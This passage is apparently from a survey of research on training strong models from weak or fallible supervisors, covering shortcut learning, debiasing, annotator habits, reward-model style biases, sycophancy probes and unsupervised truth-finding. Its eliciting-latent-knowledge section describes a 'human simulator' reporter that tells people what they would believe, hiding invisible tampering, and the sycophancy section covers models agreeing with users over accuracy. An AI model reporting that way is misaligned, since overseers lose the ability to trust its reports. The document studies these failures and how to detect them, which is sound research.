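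In its probe experiments, EleutherAI varied the limit on the student's capacity. It trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Llama's middle layer, with the supervisor's labels as targets. One was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The other was a *nearest-neighbour* probe, which finds the $k$ training examples whose activations are most similar to the new example's and averages their labels. Raising $k$ averages the labels over a wider region, which smooths away exceptions and keeps whatever varies most across the activations.

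They used these probes in three ways:

- The probe's own predictions replaced the student's.
- The probe picked out the 10% of labels it disagreed with most, and the student trained on the rest.
- The probe relabelled the whole training set, and the student trained on the new labels.

All three did poorly compared with ordinary training, although the probes beat the fine-tuned student on a few datasets. A few of the PGRs were extremely low. Tightening the limit did not fix this. As $k$ rose above 50, results improved slowly on a few datasets but got steadily worse on most. The logistic probe, when it worked, did best at a moderate penalty.

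EleutherAI also trained a fresh copy of the student on the first student's predictions, hoping to keep it closer to what it had already learned. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. They remark that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. The same could happen with a very tight penalty.

They suggest that plain training may already extract nearly everything Llama knows about these tasks. If so, limiting the student's capacity could add little, and the result would not be evidence about supervisors with simpler mistakes.

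### Weak models as detectors of shortcuts

Research on *dataset bias* uses weak models for nearly the opposite purpose. The labels are usually correct, but some easy cue predicts them in the training data and fails elsewhere. Several groups assume that a weak model will learn the cue first, and use that model's mistakes to steer a stronger model away from the cue.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when such a cue does harm. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit went together in 99% of the training images, then tested on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% right, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour got 99.97%, compared with 100%. The same correlation did damage only when the cue was easier to learn than the target.

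The harmful cue also showed up in the training curves. The loss on images that fitted the colour rule dropped quickly towards zero, while the loss on images that broke it first rose and started to fall only when the network had nearly finished learning the images that fitted.

Nam and colleagues use this pattern to train two networks side by side. The first trains with generalized cross-entropy, the loss that Liu, Dong and Lei used to make a student ignore implausible labels. Here it strengthens the network's early preference for the cue, and the labels that look implausible are the valuable exceptions. The second network trains on every example with the weight

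$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the second network's own loss. If an image fits the cue, the losses might be 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. If it contradicts the cue, they might be 4 and 1, for a weight of 0.8. With colour and digit matched in 99.5% of the training images, the method raised accuracy on the unbiased test from 35.3% to 63.4%.

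*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gets a similar effect from early stopping. The method trains a network for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network of the same design on all the data, with each of those examples repeated several times. In the Waterbirds dataset, images of waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the first network's errors.

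| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, trained twice | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% → 93.3% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the cue) | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% → 88.0% |

The method is sensitive to how long the first network trains. On Waterbirds, it worked well with 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse with many fewer or many more. Liu and colleagues chose such settings using a validation set with labels for both the bird and the background. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, and 119 images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone has to know what the cue is to label it.

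### Small models as detectors

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) weakened the detector by making it smaller. The main model was BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and the detector was TinyBERT, a pretrained model with 4 million. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, sentences that share many words tend to follow from each other.

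A test set called HANS contains pairs of sentences that share many words. In half of the pairs the second sentence follows from the first, and in the other half it doesn't. TinyBERT got 99.8% of the first half right and 0.4% of the second, so it was relying almost entirely on shared words. BERT-base, a larger model, got 98.1% and 26.7%, so it had learned the same shortcut but relied on it less than TinyBERT did.

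The two models then form a *product of experts*. Sanh and colleagues train TinyBERT first and freeze it. While BERT-base trains, they add TinyBERT's score for each answer to BERT's and compute the loss on the sum. At test time they use BERT alone. In a yes-or-no version, the push on BERT's score for the right answer is

$$1 - \sigma(m + w)$$

where $m$ is BERT's score, $w$ is TinyBERT's and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. If BERT is undecided ($m = 0$), the push is 0.05 when TinyBERT is confidently right ($w = 3$) and 0.95 when it is confidently wrong ($w = -3$). BERT therefore learns mostly from the examples on which the shortcut fails.

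This raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs where it does. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by about three points.

Sanh and colleagues also varied the size of the detector. With a detector of 41 million parameters, BERT correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but only 3% of those in which it does, so it was more or less applying the shared-words rule in reverse. Its accuracy on the ordinary test data was 28%, which is worse than guessing among three answers. The larger detector had learned much of the real task as well as the shortcut, and BERT learned to avoid both.

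### Mixed capacity ensembles

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) found the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. When they trained a smaller model alone, froze it and combined it with a larger one, the larger model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. To avoid this, they train both at once, so that the smaller model is less likely to learn the whole task.

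For each example, they add the log-probabilities from the two models and a term for how common each answer is, and turn the total into a joint prediction. The loss is

$$\text{loss}(\text{joint prediction}) + 0.2 \times \text{loss}(\text{smaller model alone})$$

Either model could supply the simple cue to the joint prediction, but the second term falls only if the smaller model learns the cue. Training therefore tends to put the cue in the smaller model, leaving the larger model to learn the patterns that the smaller one can't represent. Clark and colleagues use only the larger model at test time.

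A further step stops the two models from learning the same thing. On each batch, before the models' outputs are combined, a small classifier turns each output into the best prediction it can support alone. Suppose a cue makes "yes" four times as likely as "no", and both models have learned it. Each then gives odds of 4 to 1, and combining them multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, which is overconfident. Training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one model.

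Clark and colleagues tested the larger model on data where the cue is misleading or uninformative:

| Task | Ordinary training | Mixed capacity ensemble | A method designed around the known cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Sentence pairs that one sentence alone doesn't give away | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Sentence pairs with many shared words (HANS) | 61.0% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
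| Animals against misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

Letting the smaller model rule out very unlikely answers accounted for about two points of the gain on questions about pictures. The step that keeps the models from overlapping slightly worsened results on the animal task.

The two models must differ in capacity. When they were the same size, the one in the larger model's place often did worse than a model with no correction. The right size for the smaller model also varied. For sentence pairs, a simple model of individual words worked, but a classifier on BERT's third or sixth layer did not. Clark and colleagues kept the weight at 0.2 for every task, but they chose it partly using examples in which the cue was misleading.

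They considered the more direct approach of regularising a single model but rejected it because it isn't obvious how to penalise simple patterns. Weight decay, dropout and early stopping generally penalise complicated ones.

### When the supervisor is wrong as well

An example that a weak model gets wrong is probably an exception to a shortcut if the labels are correct, but if the supervisor is fallible, the label might be wrong instead. The debiasing methods give such examples extra weight, which makes sense if they are exceptions, whereas EleutherAI dropped the labels that a probe disagreed with, which makes sense if they are mistakes.

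Suppose we train a restricted student, which can follow only one feature, on the 1,000 answers, 400 of which the graders judge by length. We then collect the labels it disagrees with, change their weight and train a second student with the same restriction.

If the first student reads correctness with 75% accuracy, it follows length and disagrees with 300 labels. Those labels are all correct, because the graders went against length only when they knew the subject. If it reads correctness perfectly, it follows correctness and disagrees with 200 labels, all of them wrong.

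| Weight on the disputed labels | Second student, reads correctness with 75% accuracy | Second student, reads correctness perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dropped) | Follows length, 50% accurate | Follows correctness, 100% accurate |
| 1 (unchanged) | Follows length, 50% accurate | Follows correctness, 100% accurate |
| 3 | Follows correctness, 75% accurate | Follows length, 50% accurate |
| 10 | Follows the opposite of length, 50% accurate | Follows length, 50% accurate |

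Extra weight corrects the student in the middle column if the weight is between about 1.2 and 5.7. Above that, the second student favors short answers, much as BERT reversed the shared-words rule when its detector was too strong. In the right-hand column, any weight above 1.5 makes a perfect student judge by length.

Debiasing therefore works only when the cue is more accessible than the concept, which is when a capacity limit fails. It does harm in the cases where a limit would work. We can't tell from the supervisor's labels which case we are in. In the middle column, the student that follows length agrees with more of the labels than the student that follows correctness, so if we chose between them by that agreement, we would choose the wrong one.

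These methods also need training examples that break the simple pattern. Sanh and colleagues added a prefix to each training example that usually indicated its label. When the prefix was right for at least 60% of examples, their method was less affected by it than ordinary training was, but the method's accuracy dropped as that share approached 100%. If every prompt contains the supervisor's answer, a student that copies it matches every label, so there are no exceptions to reweight.

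### Small models and restricted large ones

A small pretrained model and a large model with a limit on its training are both weak, but for different reasons. The small model may never have formed good features for the concept. The large one may have them but not use them, because a short run or a small set of labels favours the most prominent features. Loosening the limit can recover the concept in the large model, while the small one would need better pretraining.

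A small model and a full-sized model trained on little data can be almost interchangeable as detectors of shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues cite an experiment by Utama and colleagues in which the detector was a full-sized BERT-base fine-tuned on only 2,000 examples. The main model then correctly classified 55.2% of the HANS pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, compared with 56.4% when the detector was TinyBERT.

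Making a model smaller can also increase its own reliance on shortcuts. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared BERT-base with versions compressed by distillation or pruning. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Pruning* removes weights that seem unimportant, which in most of these tests were the smallest ones. On HANS, a test of whether models rely on shortcuts, guessing would score 50%.

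| Model | Parameters | Ordinary test data | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 40% of weights pruned | 65 million | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 33 million | 81.8% | 52.2% |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six-layer model pretrained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% |

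Pruning 40% of the weights barely hurt performance on ordinary data but removed half of BERT's small advantage over guessing on HANS. The gap between examples that a shortcut solves and harder ones also widened, from 16.1 points at 40% pruning to 22.7 points at 85%. The last two models in the table did about as badly on HANS without any distillation, so reduced size seems to account for most of the loss there. The loss was smaller on at least one other task, recognising equivalent questions, where DistilBERT was barely more biased than BERT-base.

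All of these models trained on correct labels, so the results don't measure how much of a supervisor's error the student copies. But they fit the filtering argument, because the reduced models kept the easy cue and lost more of the harder concept.

Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on reviews and comments in which an irrelevant feature correlated with the rating or emotion. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, for example, the word "honestly" appeared more often in reviews with higher ratings. They then reversed the correlation and measured the drop in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

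| Shortcut in the Yelp reviews | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Formal or casual style | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The Llama models were usually more robust than BERT, but Llama 2 13B had a larger drop than the 7B model on all five Yelp shortcuts. Only its drops on the two style shortcuts were statistically significant, so much of the 0.56 may come from variation between runs. On an emotion dataset, the 13B model did better than the 7B model on three of five shortcuts.

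Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may make a model more sensitive to subtle features, and so more prone to subtle shortcuts. An early, small model might not distinguish Hemingway's style from Shakespeare's well enough to use style as a shortcut when judging a review. A stronger model can both recognise the style and judge the review, and its size alone doesn't determine which is easier for it to learn.

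## Why human mistakes may be simple for a language model

People's mistakes may be easier for a language model to copy than a small model's mistakes, because the language model was pretrained to predict what people write. A student could fit the labels by predicting what the labeller would say, including the labeller's mistakes.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this worry with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a faked picture of it. To predict the faked picture, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, even if nobody watching the video could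 detect it.

The developers therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on people's answers, using only cases simple enough for people to feel confident. Two very different reporters would fit this training:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and reports what it indicates.
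- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from it, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what is going on. If the tampering is invisible, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

When people label everything correctly, the two reporters fit the labels equally well, and the outcome depends on which one training favours. The human simulator fits better if people make systematic mistakes. We can use the description-length formula of Marty and colleagues to calculate when this better fit outweighs a complexity penalty. Suppose the direct translator takes 10,000 fewer bits to learn, so the penalty favours it. If people mislabel 1% of cases in a way the simulator predicts perfectly, the simulator saves 0.081 bits per label and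 overtakes the translator after about 124,000 labels. If they mislabel one case in a million, it overtakes the translator after about 470 million labels.

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the tie because they think mistakes in the labels are easier to deal with. If training favoured the honest reporter on perfect labels, it would still do so with some small number of mistakes. To deal with mistakes, they suggest counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better, training an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the result.

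### Penalties and their counterexamples

The obvious way to choose between the human simulator and the direct translator is to penalise complexity, and Christiano and colleagues mention early stopping and weight decay as ways to do this. The direct translator seems simpler because it only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it.

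The complexity of simulating a person depends only on how complicated the person is, whereas translation becomes more complex as the predictor's way of representing the world moves further from ours. One worked example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move diagonally. A reporter that translates needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator, which is a reporter that predicts what a person would say, uses rules for how the objects behave, and the complexity of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler, and a complexity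 penalty selects it.

They try several other penalties, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* add one based on how much the answers vary. (The centre, a research non-profit, also published the original report.)

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Long computation | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason as a person would | In a huge predictor, looking up the answer may take longer than the person's reasoning |
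| Using results that the predictor computes late | The simulator seems to need the finished video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | The simulator can check which predictor it is reading and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Inconsistency between similar cases | People may notice that the reporter misses tampering only when it is hard to see | The simulator can learn to keep its stories consistent |
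| Answers that vary too little | The truth can differ between cases that look the same to people | The simulator can use the predictor's activations as a random seed and pick among plausible stories |

Better labels don't necessarily help either. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A simulator of an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts would get them right. That second simulator would still miss tampering that depends on physics nobody understands.

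These are all worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They think the penalty on computation may still work with cleverly chosen training data, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Their counterexamples rule out a guarantee by showing that a complexity penalty *can* select the human simulator, but they don't establish how often real networks would learn one.

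### Imitation saliency

In practice, a student may not have to build its model of people from scratch. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. Imitating people could then add very little complexity to the reporter. They leave this reuse out of their main argument because the human simulator can be the simpler reporter even without it.

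Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about their own experiments and call it *imitation saliency*. A very capable future model will probably have prominent representations of human behaviour, but the students in their experiments may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small language model.

Burns and colleagues also describe *pretraining leakage*. Their student models were pretrained on a lot of text in which people do the tasks well, which may have made the intended concept artificially easy to elicit. If a future model can do something that no person can, its pretraining text won't contain examples of people doing it. So the mistakes may have been less accessible to these students, and the intended concept more accessible, than they would be to a superhuman student with human supervisors. Both points are conjectures, and Burns and colleagues did not measure either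 effect.

### Habits in text that people wrote

Plenty of evidence shows that people leave simple patterns in training data. A well-known case comes from *natural language inference*, the sentence-pair task that Sanh and colleagues used to test BERT. To build the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, researchers showed paid workers one sentence (the premise) and asked them to write three others (the hypotheses): one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and a neutral one that did neither.

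Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, although the task should be close to impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label gets 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI.

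The workers had taken shortcuts. They often contradicted a premise by negating something. They wrote sentences that followed from the premise by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They added a purpose or a reason to the neutral sentences, which made those sentences longer. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example used the words "animals" and "outdoors".

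Models that saw both sentences seem to have used the same patterns. Three strong models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier got right, and 69% to 73% on the others. This gap may be partly because some examples are easier for any model.

The workers' habits were therefore easy to learn, but they weren't mistakes. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the artifacts do not make any particular label wrong. The habits also appeared in the student's input, because the workers wrote the sentences. A person who grades answers written by someone else leaves no such trace in the input, so the student has to infer the grader's habits from the verdicts.

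*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such patterns in hypotheses written by language models too. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so the models may share habits that people don't have.

The patterns may be avoidable. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing. But scores that low may only mean that the models kept giving the same answer, so a classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a harder test.

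### Recognising the annotator

A model can also learn a particular person's habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people had written most of the examples in the two question sets.

Adding the writer's identity to the input raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. When BERT was trained to recognise the five most productive writers from the text, its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

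Models may also rely on knowing the writers. When the test questions in OpenBookQA came from five people who had written none of the training questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results for the other datasets were mixed. To check whether some writers' questions were just harder, Geva and colleagues moved a few questions by a productive writer into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets. It hardly changed on MultiNLI, perhaps because MultiNLI is far larger and less dominated by a few writers.

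These habits may be detectable without being prominent. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined the explanations that annotators gave for their labels in natural language inference. Some annotators consistently wrote longer explanations or used more words such as "might". But in a map of the explanations' embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), the annotators were thoroughly mixed, because the content of the sentences accounted for most of the variation. A student would need large weights to use a habit like that, so a weight penalty would discourage it.

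### Mistakes that people make about images

To study human mistakes, we need human labels for examples whose correct answers are known. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with three workers labeling each image. They then made a synthetic set of mistakes with the same confusion rates. Trucks were mislabeled as cars equally often, for example, but the mislabeled trucks were chosen at random.

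Among images of the same true class, groups that looked different had different patterns of human mistakes, and a statistical test put the probability of this happening by chance at about $10^{-36}$. Training a standard network on the human mistakes harmed it more than training it on the synthetic ones, and the network became confident in the human mistakes more readily.

| Human labels used for training | Share wrong | Accuracy, standard training | Loss compared with synthetic mistakes | Accuracy, method built on early stopping |
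|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 4.4 points | 94.7% |
| One worker per image | 17% | 85.0% | 6.0 points | 95.1% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 9.0 points | 92.7% |

With correct labels, standard training reached 92.9% and the method in the last column, by Bai and colleagues, reached 94.8%. Getting 40% of the labels wrong lowered that method's score by only about two points. The method does more than stop early, so we can't credit the limit with the whole improvement. Another method that discourages networks from memorising wrong labels did slightly better with human mistakes than with synthetic ones.

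People's mistakes about these images were thus predictable enough to mislead an unrestricted network, but the true class was apparently still easier to learn, which is when limiting a network's capacity should work. However, vision networks are good at telling trucks from cars, and these workers were mostly struggling with blurry pictures. The extra damage was also much smaller, at 1.2 points, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Some of the "mistakes" there were reasonable. For example, workers labelled a picture of a man holding a flatfish as a man, but the official label was the fish.

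### Style in preference data

For language models, the closest parallel to the graders who like long answers is a reward model trained on people's choices between two responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models rely on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to 100 queries, exaggerating that feature and keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people.

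The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They mostly agreed on lists, because people liked lists too. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

Some of this could have come from the labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses used a list, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that became a clear one in the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data.

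We'd expect a student to exaggerate its supervisor's habit if the habit is more accessible than the concept. But the comparison of rewritten pairs overstates the effect, because when two responses differ only in jargon, a model with even a tiny preference for jargon will choose it every time. The choices therefore show the direction of a preference much better than its strength. Different people judged the rewritten pairs and labelled the training data, and in ordinary responses jargon may accompany real expertise. All four reward models had the same training data, and the experiment did not compare tighter and looser capacity limits.

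Whether a preference for a certain style counts as a mistake depends on the intended concept. A preference for lists is a systematic error if developers want to know which response is correct, but it is part of the answer if they want to know what people like. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, argues that many such effects reflect how people really judge rather than labelling errors, which makes them hard to remove during data collection. It adds that some users may not read both responses and may vote on length, tone or formatting.

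Other work tries to explain preferences with a small number of readable features. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such features. According to the paper, the features that raise the reward include one for calculation and programming and one for ethical considerations such as privacy. So when a few features predict people's choices, those features aren't necessarily superficial. However, these are selected examples, and a language model wrote the feature descriptions.

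### Probes for sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. It can enter training when people prefer responses that share their views. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) trains a linear probe on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic responses from others. The best probe reached 94% accuracy with about 320 training examples, and probes at 14 consecutive layers exceeded 90%. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses the same kind of probe on language models themselves.

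The probe learned to detect agreement more easily than sycophancy. When its training examples were all questions of opinion, it flagged any agreement as sycophantic, even agreement with a true statement. Papadatos and Freedman had to add examples in which the user was sometimes right, and label agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

They then tested whether two reward models rewarded sycophancy. A chatbot commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. It wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. If the reward model rewards sycophancy, choosing from more comments should make the chosen comment follow the user's opinion more closely.

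Choosing from more comments made the feedback more sycophantic with UltraRM, a reward model trained on a mixture of human and synthetic preferences. With Starling-RM, trained only on synthetic preferences, it made the feedback less sycophantic. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward reduced sycophancy with both models, so the probe had detected something relevant in each. A reward model can therefore represent sycophancy clearly enough for a probe to detect, even if the model doesn't reward it. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that truthfulness may have been more prominent in Starling-RM's training data, or that the model was too small to learn to favour sycophancy. Because UltraRM was also larger, the comparison can't isolate the effect of human labels.

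### Mistakes that are hard to predict

Not all human mistakes are this simple. Some come from one person's gaps in knowledge, or from a misreading that depends on what the person had just been thinking about. A student would need a detailed model of that person to predict these mistakes, and usually some way to tell who labelled the example.

Mistakes that differ between people also partly cancel. Take the graders who judge 40% of answers by length, and suppose some of them favour long answers and the rest favour short ones. If the student can't tell who graded what, it learns from the average:

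| Graders who favour long answers | Average label | Reading accuracy above which the student follows correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.6y + 0.4c$ | 83% |
| 70% | $0.6y + 0.16c$ | 63% |
| 50% | $0.6y$ | 50% |

The graders are equally accurate in every row. A student with limited capacity is at risk of copying the mistakes that people share, and hiring more graders removes only the mistakes that they don't share.

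A language model's training text contains many statements of each widespread misconception. But writers often mention a misconception in order to correct it, so a pretrained model may represent the claim together with the fact that it is false. *SparseRM* (2025) provides slight evidence of this. It predicts preferences from sparse features of the language model Gemma 2, and one of its tests uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. On that test, four of the ten most useful features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks".

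The labels in that test favoured the true answers, so the test shows that the concept was available to the student. It does not show that the student would choose that concept if its supervisors believed the misconception. A sentence such as "most people think that bulls hate the colour red, but they can hardly see it" teaches a model both the truth and the popular answer. Tests that set the truth directly against an opinion, such as a political group's or a fictional character's, could show which of the two a restricted student learns from mistaken labels.

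## When truth competes with a more prominent feature

Several groups have run tests of this kind, mostly with linear probes. The probes get either correct labels or none, so the tests don't quite match a student learning from a fallible supervisor. The tests without labels are still informative, because which feature the probe finds then depends only on how accessible each feature is.

### Looking for truth without labels

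The best-known method is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It takes a yes-or-no question, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's activations on both. It subtracts the average activation for each ending, which removes most of the trace of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A linear probe then turns the activations into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the two versions are true. For each question, the loss is

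$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes uncertain outputs, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can behave as consistently as truth, contrary to the hope that few would. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has zero loss, even if the feature is whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute such a feature or would learn it, since both depend on the model's activations.

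The researchers tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using positive and negative film reviews. They compared CCS with two standard methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, and a method that sorts the activations into two clusters. All three did well on ordinary prompts. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA, clustering and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by sentiment.

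The added word is the same in both copies of a question, so it cancels out when a method compares them. The probes must therefore have found a combination of the word and the answer. A linear student needs the same kind of combination to copy a supervisor who reverses the label on long answers, and this experiment suggests that these can be quite prominent.

Opinions had a similar effect in another version, where the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched. In an instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow requests, the methods predicted her opinion only after the prompt had repeated it several times.

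A subtler version used a topic-classification task. Its worked examples showed Alice avoiding the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given and the rest gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and clustering stayed accurate.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so a linear classifier could find the right answer. On one task with a smaller model, it succeeded while the methods without labels did no better than chance. However, Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training examples, which overstates how well it would do on new ones.

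If only a few features behaved like truth, it would be feasible to list them all and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. Features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

### Approval, punctuation and tense

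The Banana test is artificial, and newer work uses more realistic distractions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suppose that developers have a hard task without labels and an easy task with correct ones. In their tests of prominent features, they used Llama 3.1 8B with no training beyond pretraining, and compared these methods:

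- Prompting asks the model directly. A *bootstrapped* version also shows it examples with labels from its own earlier answers.
- CCS and PCA look for a direction in the activations without using labels.
- An *easy-to-hard* probe trains on correctly labelled statements that one number is larger than another, in the hope that it will also work on the hard task.
- A combined probe adds the CCS loss on the hard task to the ordinary loss on the easy one.
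- Ensembles add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components.

In one test, the model saw a school maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution and had to judge which was better. The researchers then gave one solution, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to its correctness.

| Added feature | What the model sees | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A professor gave the same answer as one solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
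| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stays within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's approval is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately, so they inferred the ranking from the same drops it is meant to explain. A professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, is also evidence about which solution is correct. Professors are usually right about school maths, so a model that isn't sure has some reason to defer to one.

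### Political leaning and toxicity

The other tests used features that were already in the text. One dataset contained political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with the leaning labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except the ensembles of principal components still agreed more with the leaning labels.

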